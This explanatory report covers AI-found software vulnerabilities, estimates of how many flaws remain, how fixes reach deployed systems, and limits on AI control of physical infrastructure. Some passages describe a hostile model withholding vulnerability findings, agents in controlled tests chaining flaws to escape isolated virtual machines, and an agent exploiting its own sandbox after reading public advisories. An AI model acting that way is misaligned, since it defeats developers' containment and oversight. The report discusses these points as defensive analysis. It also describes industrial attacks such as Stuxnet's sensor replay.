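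Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it slightly to make more inputs. Some memory errors don't crash a program, so developers add a checking tool that stops the program whenever it touches memory it shouldn't. Each crash comes with an input that reproduces it, so false alarms are rare.

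A fuzzer finds only the flaws its inputs trigger. For years, fuzzers missed a flaw in Firefox that required a web page with a special setting on a table cell and more than 65,535 table rows, enough to overflow a 16-bit number. Tests can also run every line of a function and still miss a flaw, as they did with the line of C that failed on −1 and 0. Google (2024) reports that a fuzzing program written by AI found a new flaw in cJSON, a library for reading data, in a function that people had already fuzzed. Fuzzers also tend to miss logic errors such as showing a user someone else's file, which doesn't crash the program.

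### AI that tests its own suspicions

In 2025 a researcher described how OpenAI's o3 model found an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code by reading it (Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had also tried having models read its code, but they raised too many false alarms. The results improved once the models could run tests. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the process:

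1. The system gives a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers the bug.
2. The model reads the code, forms a suspicion and writes a test, such as a web page.
3. It runs the test. If nothing goes wrong, it changes the test or drops the suspicion.
4. The system removes duplicates, and engineers rate and fix what remains.

Many copies do this at once, each in its own temporary virtual machine. Mozilla also had models look for ways to escape the sandbox in which Firefox displays web pages. Fuzzers rarely find such escapes. Mozilla let the models rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as an attacker who had already taken it over could, but nothing outside it.

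Checking a suspected flaw this way can be cheap. A tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel averaged 22 minutes and $3.60 per suspected flaw, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*.

### What the models found in Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. The 22 were part of a batch of more than 100 bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

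Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. Those were among 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the other 152, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with methods such as fuzzing. That last third, about 37 bugs, is more than Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025.

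Mozilla credits the rise from 22 to 271 both to better models and to the testing system it built and learned to use between the two searches.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a memory error high if an ordinary visit to a web page could trigger it, and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit it. Most such errors would give an attacker control of only one sandboxed part of the browser, so an attacker would usually need to combine several flaws.

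### Counts at other companies

Business Standard (2026) gives July figures for Chrome, Microsoft, Oracle and the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built on the CVE catalogue. The Linux figures come from a kernel maintainer's chart that TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes.

| What the figure counts | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: security fixes in a month | 20 to 30 | 423 in April |
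| Chrome: fixes in one update | 11 | 433 in July |
| Microsoft: flaws disclosed in July | just over a fifth as many | 642 |
| Oracle: fixes in the July update | 309 | 1,449 |
| Linux kernel: CVE entries per release | about 500 | over 1,500 in version 7.2 |
| US national database: new entries | slightly more in all of 2025 | 45,207 by late July |

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an AI search of Chrome's code that found a sandbox escape more than 13 years old. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and the year's total passed 1,800 by the end of July, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

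### How much of the rise is real

The national database is the weakest evidence in the table, because its total also depends on record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) says that GitHub and the security company VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the catalogue. The amount of software in the world is also growing, and some open-source projects are getting their first serious security check. FIRST, an association of security response teams, still attributed most of the increase to AI. Its forecast of 66,000 entries for the year now looks low, since the total would reach nearly 80,000 at the pace recorded up to late July.

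One CVE entry can also cover any number of bugs. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs into three entries for Firefox 150. This confused a reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), who objected that the release notes credited Claude with only three flaws. Those three flaws came from earlier work, and the 271 in the title were inside the combined entries.

Counts from a single company are more reliable because the same people usually count in a similar way each time. Google itself found 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. Two of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old, which also suggests that searches have improved rather than that software has suddenly become worse.

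A rise in the number of flaws found doesn't mean an equal rise in danger. Most of the Linux entries are low priority or concern obsolete code, and the US government's list of exploited flaws had not started growing faster by July. Kernel maintainers got rid of dozens of flaws without having to repair them by deleting old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an early digital telephone technology.

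### Project Glasswing: findings and confirmed flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects and published these figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Findings the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
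| Of those, findings that experts assessed | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the assessed findings | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

If the unassessed findings are confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The rate may be lower, because the experts could have assessed the clearest cases first.

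Few of the findings have led to a fix. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that by 22 May Anthropic had passed 1,596 findings to 281 projects, which had confirmed patches for 97. After five months, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the project's public ledger and a larger number that were duplicates or had been withdrawn. VulnCheck therefore questions Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that are real, which by then was 91.4%. It points to the five vulnerabilities the model reported in curl, a tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also calls the data fishy and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

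Both sides could be partly right. A duplicate is a real flaw that someone else reported first. An outside expert may also confirm a bug that the project's own developers consider harmless because they know an attacker can't reach it. The number of fixes depends partly on how much time the developers have. Still, the developers' verdicts are better evidence of how useful the findings are, and Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing those verdicts for every finding.

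The Times Leader editorial reports that Glasswing participants found 129,000 "verified" flaws between April and July. It doesn't explain what verification involved, so we shouldn't compare that total with the 1,587.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many flaws a program has. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

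Suppose team A finds 100 flaws in a program, and team B, working independently, finds 80. They have 40 in common. Team B found 40 of team A's 100, so it seems to find 40% of the flaws in the program. If its 80 flaws are 40% of the total, the total is 200:

total = A's flaws × B's flaws ÷ flaws in common = 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200

Together the teams found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different flaws, which leaves 60.

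This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Here is a program with 1,000 flaws, most of them hard to find, in which the teams would get the same results on average:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Found by team A | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Found by team B | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Found by both | 39.2 | 0.8 | 40 |

The formula still gives 200, but 860 flaws remain instead of 60. Nearly all the overlap comes from easy flaws, so the estimate is very weak evidence of how many hard ones there are. A flaw that neither team could find has no effect on the estimate.

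The formula can also give too high a total if the teams are good at finding different kinds of flaws, because they will then find few of the same ones. The estimate is therefore a reasonable minimum when the two searches have similar strengths, but not when they use very different methods.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Google's data on two such methods, a fuzzer called Fuzzilli and an AI system called BigSleep. Both check new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 bug reports and Fuzzilli 316. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to BigSleep's 95. But once Groß excluded duplicates, intended behaviour and reports that hadn't led to a fix, BigSleep was slightly ahead, by 45 to 37.

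Groß puts the overlap at 25%, but says this way of comparing bug reports tends to underestimate it. Separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 suggested about 60%. If these percentages are shares of all distinct flaws found, the formula gives about 36 unfound flaws at 25% overlap and about 3 at 60%. This range is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless for judging V8. Still, each method found many flaws that the other missed, which supports Groß's advice to use both.

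### Do flaws run out?

Searching for flaws is most useful if it noticeably reduces how many remain, or if attackers would otherwise have found the same ones. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, studied when people discovered flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that they were running out. If so many remain, fixing one does little good, while announcing it helps attackers until everyone has installed the patch.

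*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful result. The study traced each flaw in the operating system OpenBSD to when it entered the code. Over seven and a half years, people found fewer and fewer flaws in the code that had been there from the start, which fits the decay that Google later measured. But the decline was slow, as flaws in that original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

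*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines more than 200 zero-day exploits. An exploit remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. Outsiders found only about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws within a year. At that rate, defenders would seldom find the particular flaw an attacker was keeping secret.

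AI probably raises the rate of rediscovery, because many people now run similar models on the same code. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, reports that two companies independently found the same two serious flaws in the programming language PHP within days of each other, although the code was more than ten years old. That is only one case, but two very different tools also had at least a 25% overlap on V8 in six months, which suggests that a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is now too low for heavily searched code. More rediscovery weakens Rescorla's objection, because a fix is then more likely to take a flaw away from an attacker, and it makes leaving a known flaw unfixed riskier.

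### Can defenders find them all?

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Bobby Holley of Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Attackers have had an advantage because only experts could find some flaws. An attacker can spend months of expert work looking for one flaw, but a defender can't do that for every part of a browser. Holley says the AI model Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that people can, so defenders can now search without months of expert work. He also says it has found nothing that an elite researcher couldn't have found. People designed Firefox in parts that they can reason about separately, so he doesn't expect future models to discover flaws that nobody can understand.

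This is a good argument that defenders can find every kind of flaw. It doesn't show that they can find every flaw, because a model may recognise a kind of mistake and still miss many examples of it. Also, once someone has explained a flaw, it is easy to think a person could have found it.

A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, but browsers change every day. As in the earlier example of the C program with 400 memory flaws, the total settles where developers add flaws as fast as they remove them. A better search lowers that total, but not to zero if it still misses some flaws. If AI-written code doubles the rate at which developers add flaws, the total doubles too.

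Google says scans of the whole code base can't keep up with changes to Chrome, so it also has models check each change before it becomes part of the browser. Even a perfect scan can go out of date because, Google warns, a small change can create a vulnerability in distant code that was safe before.

Holley acknowledges in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as the models improve. He calls keeping code understandable essential for browsers and operating systems. His optimism depends on code staying understandable, but developers who let AI write most of their code can't assume it will.

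One reader of Schneier's blog objected that people find more bugs every time they look harder, so developers should prove programs correct instead. Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can get fixes to users quickly. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, he expects a more dangerous period first, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. The Internet Security Research Group says nobody knows how this will turn out.

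### Searching the same code again

The best test of Holley's claim is to search the same program again with a stronger model. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, using GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says several generations of models had already helped harden the browser. The April search was therefore far from complete, and Mozilla had written soon afterward that more flaws remained.

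The new search found fewer high-severity flaws than the 180 in April, even with a newer model. We would expect this if flaws were running out, but the two searches may have differed in effort, and Firefox's code had changed in between. The ages of the 81 flaws would help explain the result by showing how many the earlier models missed and how many developers have added since April. A cleaner test would run both models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

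New flaws have also kept turning up in other programs. AI Central reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for about $10,000. An agent from the startup depthfirst found 21 unknown flaws in the same library for about $1,000. Dixon (2026) reports in *What Is AI-Assisted Vulnerability Research?* that Chrome 158, released on 17 November, fixed another 204 security issues. Google has changed how often it releases Chrome, so this number can't be compared directly with the July figure.

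Stronger models also find new ways to exploit known flaws. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same research tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The model also showed that 30 known problems in Firefox were worse than people had thought. A developer who postpones a fix because nobody can exploit the flaw may have to reconsider when the next model comes out.

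There is no sign yet that this has stopped. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested models on real systems, where success can require finding a new vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%. Neither solved any task in the hardest group, which leaves room for later models to find more.

### Searching a software boundary

Finding nearly all the flaws is more realistic for a small software boundary than for a browser. A developer can stop changing the code and have several models, a fuzzer and a few experts search the same 85,000 lines repeatedly. The boundary isn't ready while new searches keep finding serious flaws. When two different searches find nothing new, that is good evidence that few flaws remain, but only flaws that searchers of that strength can find.

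This limit is a serious problem for AI companies because they test each new model inside a boundary that only earlier models have searched for flaws, and the new model may be better at finding them. A company can have the new model search a copy of the boundary, but a hostile model could withhold some of its findings. When OpenAI ran controlled tests of this kind on its own systems, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

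It helps to remove a whole escape route instead of repairing one flaw at a time. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes (shared templates for JavaScript objects) in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla made these prototypes unchangeable by default. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches and saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

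## Getting fixes into systems already in use

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the affected machines are running the fix. For a widely used product, this can take months, and some machines never get the fix.

### From a report to an installed fix

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps it secret until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maker confirms the flaw, changes the code, tests the change and releases a new version. Each owner of an affected system then has to install it, which often requires more testing and a restart.

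Owners have good reason to test. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Releasing a fix carefully takes weeks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux made by Canonical. At least two senior members of the kernel team must approve a change to a stable kernel, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. After a cutoff date, Canonical spends a week building the new kernels and confirming that they start, then a week testing them on certified hardware. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) reports that Canonical now plans to start a two-week cycle every week, so that it can release a new kernel weekly without shortening the tests. Customers who can't wait may install a kernel that has had only the first week's checks, at their own risk.

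A workaround can protect machines until a fix is ready. In May 2026 Canonical had to respond to Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary program raise its privileges. Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) describes how Canonical started a release early and, in the meantime, sent out an update that disabled the affected part of the kernel. For later flaws, Canonical aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure if a safe one exists.

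### A patch shows where the flaw was

Anyone can compare a program before and after a patch. Heartbleed's patch added a check on one length field, so any reader could see that unpatched servers would accept a false length. Comparing compiled programs takes more skill, but AI models can help. CISA (2026) warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

A maker could release a patch without saying what it fixes. Attackers could still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and owners wouldn't know the update was urgent.

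Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), reporting on Google research, describes a flaw that an AI system found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within seven days.

### How fast and how often attackers use flaws

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, studied 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's CVE entry to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The longer version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), includes counts by age, from which these percentages come:

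| Time from CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| None: exploited by the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| Over 4 years | 13% | 11% |

Attackers were using nearly a quarter of these flaws by the day of publication, so owners can't assume they have the median 80 days to install a patch. The median covers only flaws that somebody exploited, which are a small minority.

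The share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than two years old and more were between a month and a year old. That could happen even if attackers got no faster, since the surge in new CVE entries gives them more recent flaws to choose from.

The median also depends heavily on whose list is used. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's own list of exploited flaws had dropped from 8.5 days to 5.0. CISA's list is much shorter. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

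Google counts 18 exploited flaws a month so far in 2026, up from an average of 10.5 in 2025. VulnCheck's count averages about 82 a month. Website software probably explains much of the gap. It accounts for 163 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Many of those are in add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for running websites.

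In Google's data, zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. Subtracting them from all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from flaws that already had a patch, and Google suggests that AI tools for studying patches may have contributed.

### Why attacks rose less than discoveries

New CVE entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. One reason for the gap is that the Linux kernel's developers give almost any bug a CVE number, even if it is of no use to attackers, as Canonical notes in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

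Attackers also don't need thousands of flaws. A criminal group that can already break into more companies than it has time to rob gains little from another hundred flaws. Defenders found many of the new flaws themselves, so patches were often available by the time the flaws became public.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. He concludes that warnings about AI-found flaws have so far been overstated. The figures count against the idea that such flaws are unusually dangerous, but with only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Google found that half of the flaws it judged likely to be AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing AI agents at critical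 systems.

These figures may change over time. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, as Garrity notes, and many of the AI-found flaws were only months old. Both sets of figures also predate GPT-6 Cyber, which wrote exploits for 948 kernel flaws.

The data include only attacks that someone noticed, so they depend on who is looking. Two companies that specialise in WordPress security were first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws. Far fewer people watch for attacks on management controllers or pumping stations, so a low count there is weak evidence of safety. A flaw that an intelligence agency uses rarely and carefully may never appear in the figures.

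### How many machines remain exposed

Suppose a maker releases a patch for 100,000 devices, and every 14 days half of the devices that still lack it get it:

devices exposed after t days = 100,000 × (1/2)^(t ÷ 14)

After 28 days, 25,000 devices are still exposed. The last column of the table shows instead the case where 20,000 of the devices never get an update.

| Days since the patch | All devices eventually updated | 20,000 never updated |
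|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 82,000 | 85,600 |
| 14 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 28 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| 80 | 1,900 | 21,500 |
| 365 | almost none | 20,000 |

An attacker as quick as the first group in the BeyondTrust case would find more than 80,000 devices open in either column.

Real updates are usually slower than in this example. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found a median time to patch of 43 days, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. If half of the remaining devices got the patch every 43 days, about 64,000 of the example's devices would still be exposed after 28 days. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* adds that the median had grown by 11 days in a year, and that attackers got in by exploiting flaws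 in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method.

Most of the exposure soon comes from the 20,000 devices that never get updated. The last column adds up to about 8.9 million device-days in the first year (a device-day is one device exposed for one day), and these devices account for 7.3 million of them. Updating the other devices twice as fast would cut the total by about 9%, while replacing half of the 20,000 at the start would cut it by 41%.

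Fixes can fail to reach the systems that need them even when they are free, as happened with Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. A flaw made public in December 2021 let attackers run code by getting a program to log a particular kind of text. Many companies had Log4j only as an indirect dependency inside someone else's product, so they didn't know they were exposed. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. In 2024 Sonatype, which runs the main registry for Java packages, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. People were therefore still building software with the flaw almost three years after the fix, although download counts don't measure how many machines were exposed. Lock files can contribute by keeping old versions in place.

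Router makers also stop writing updates for old models that still work. In early 2024, researchers at the network company Lumen found that criminals controlled more than 40,000 devices in 88 countries, mainly outdated home and small-office routers. The Chinese operation Volt Typhoon also used such routers to hide its traffic. The US Justice Department removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of them, most of which were too old to receive security updates.

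### Automated repair

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had put artificial flaws into real open-source programs. Across 70 challenges, the seven finalists together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. No single system matched these combined totals, but the AI models available at the time were much weaker than those of late 2026.

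Google's system for this, CodeMender, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, after people had reviewed them. Canonical went further in November 2026 and began offering AI-written fixes that people haven't finished reviewing. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu AI security patches are here* (2026) describes how the system, named Surge, works:

1. One AI agent reads reports of new flaws and drops those that don't affect Ubuntu.
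2. Another fetches the original developers' fix and the code around it.
3. Several models each adapt the fix to the older version of the program that Ubuntu uses.
4. A panel of other models has to agree on the best result. If it can't, a person takes over.
5. The chosen fix goes through the same automatic tests as any other Ubuntu package.

Customers get these fixes early only if they ask for them. Everyone else waits until Canonical's engineers have checked the fixes. Surge doesn't handle the kernel.

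Canonical built Surge because its staff couldn't keep up with new vulnerabilities. It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* (2026) reports that Canonical's fixes rose from about 1,400 a quarter in early 2025 to about 3,100 by mid-2026, but that October 2026 alone brought almost as many CVE entries as all of 2025. Those counts presumably include only CVEs relevant to Ubuntu.

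Surge has an easier job than the DARPA contestants, because someone has usually written a fix that it can adapt. Writing a new one requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. A patch that rejected every message would have stopped Heartbleed, but it would also have disabled the feature that contained the bug. Automatic tests would catch that mistake, but they can miss damage to a feature that nobody thought to test.

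### Legal duties

US law puts some pressure on owners to install patches. In June 2026, according to Tenable, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check whether attackers had already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. The agencies can take longer to patch lower-risk flaws.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software to report flaws in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers file the reports through a single website that also opened on 11 September, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched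 the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that this duty covers products already on the market, including those their makers no longer support. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, head of the company Copla, suggests that makers pick a product they stopped selling in 2020 and ask whether they would hear of an attack on it before their customers did. Makers also can't warn the users of an old version if they don't know who those users are.

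The duty to supply security updates starts later, on 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the duty covers products put on the market from that date, and older ones only if someone substantially modifies them. Makers will have to provide updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The technical standards many makers need to assess their own products were still missing in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*.

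Dozens of security experts objected to an early draft of the reporting rule in 2023 because it would give many government bodies details of flaws that had no patch yet. Someone who hacked one of those bodies, or the body itself, could use the details for attacks. The final law lets the authority that first receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional cases, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

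The larger gap is in old equipment. Under this law, the maker of a router sold in 2026 must report attacks on it but doesn't have to release any updates for it, even if it remains in use for ten years.

### Where patching works and where it doesn't

Schneier expects AI to favour defenders only if fixes reach users quickly. He thinks new software can meet that condition but is less sure about older software, partly because fixing a flaw requires a wider understanding of the program than finding it. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate on it. The best remaining defence would then be a filter that recognises and blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.

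The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this argument. Firefox and Chrome fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release and update themselves on most people's computers. But organisations took longer to install patches than a year earlier, and most of the growth in Google's count came from flaws that already had a patch. Finding more flaws helps people whose software updates itself, but when nobody updates a device, each published flaw only gives attackers another option.

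A software boundary around an AI should be among the easiest systems to patch, because one developer controls every copy. The developer can also stop the work until the fix is in place, which a power company usually can't do. An AI agent that can read public security notices may learn of a flaw in its own sandbox as soon as the developer does, and a capable model may need very little time to write an exploit for it. For a serious flaw, it is therefore safer to pause the agents before testing the patch.

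## Limiting what an AI can do to physical infrastructure

A power or water company usually has to keep its plant running when its software has a known flaw. Its engineers therefore need limits on damage that still hold when the software has failed or an attacker controls it. They need the same limits if an AI runs the plant.

### How a control loop works

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers programmable systems that monitor or change something physical. Most consist of control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a quantity such as the water level in a tank. A controller, which is a small, rugged computer, compares the measurement with a target called the set point and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. A loop may repeat every few milliseconds or every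 few minutes.

Operators watch the process on a screen, where they can also change set points. They usually see only the data the controller sends, so false data can mislead them. Engineers program the controllers from a separate computer called the engineering workstation. Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, which shuts the process down if a measurement passes a limit.

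### Why these systems are easy to get into but hard to wreck

Controllers often stay in use for 15 years or more, and many use protocols designed for isolated networks. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, has no way to check who sent a command. A Modbus controller will obey any device that can reach it over the network, so an attacker doesn't need an exploit. A refinery may also run for several years between planned shutdowns, which leaves few chances to install patches.

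Companies have since connected many of these networks to their offices and the internet. Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that a scan found more than 5,200 controllers of one make exposed online. The Iran-linked attackers were connecting to such controllers with the maker's own programming software. A firewall offers little protection if an attacker takes over the engineering workstation, because the firewall has to let that workstation program the controllers. Eurasia Review makes this point in *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece about a new draft of NIST's guide, published in September 2026.

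To damage an industrial plant, an attacker needs to know how its equipment can fail as well as have access to its controls. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes malware aimed at Israeli water plants in which the part meant to raise the chlorine level was unfinished and only added text to a settings file. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Sending those commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know that the flooding would destroy the compressors.

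Waterfall, a security company, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The Center for AI Safety attributes the rarity of serious attacks to restraint, but attackers' lack of engineering knowledge seems to be at least part of the reason. Attackers may be gaining that knowledge. According to the security company Dragos, cited in Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), several state-linked groups spent 2025 collecting configuration and alarm files to learn how particular processes behave.

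### What AI operates today

An AI that gives advice can affect a plant only through a person who acts on it. An AI with direct control sends commands to the equipment itself. Both kinds are in use:

| Field | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Google's first system, 2016 | Google's second system, 2018 |
| Power grids | solar forecasts for Britain's grid control room | software that trades and dispatches power from large batteries |
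| Water | leak detection, demand forecasts | pump schedules at some utilities |
| Transport | Google's suggested traffic-light timings, which city engineers approve | driverless taxis |

According to Google, the 2016 version of its AI cooling system for data centres recommended settings, and staff decided whether to use them. In the 2018 version, an AI in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the settings that it predicts will use the least energy, discarding any that break the operators' safety rules. The data centre's own control system then checks the AI's instructions against a second set of limits, and staff can switch the AI off at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

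There seems to be no public register of plants that an AI controls directly, so nobody outside the industry can say how common such plants are. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that the AI near the equipment is typically a predictive model trained for a narrow task, such as spotting early signs of a fault. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

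### Stuxnet, Ukraine, Triton and Poland

Stuxnet, a worm that attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, came to light in 2010 but had been in use since at least 2009, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analysed it, found that one version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack so that operators saw a healthy process. A pressure gauge that didn't depend on the controller could have shown them the rising pressure. Intruders also altered the data on operators' screens in the Iran-linked attacks of 2026, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*.

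In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also disabled the equipment used to close the breakers remotely, so staff drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours. A year later, the same group cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that sent commands to the breakers automatically. Operators routinely open breakers, so the equipment carried out the attackers' commands as normal. The companies recovered quickly because their staff could still run the grid by hand.

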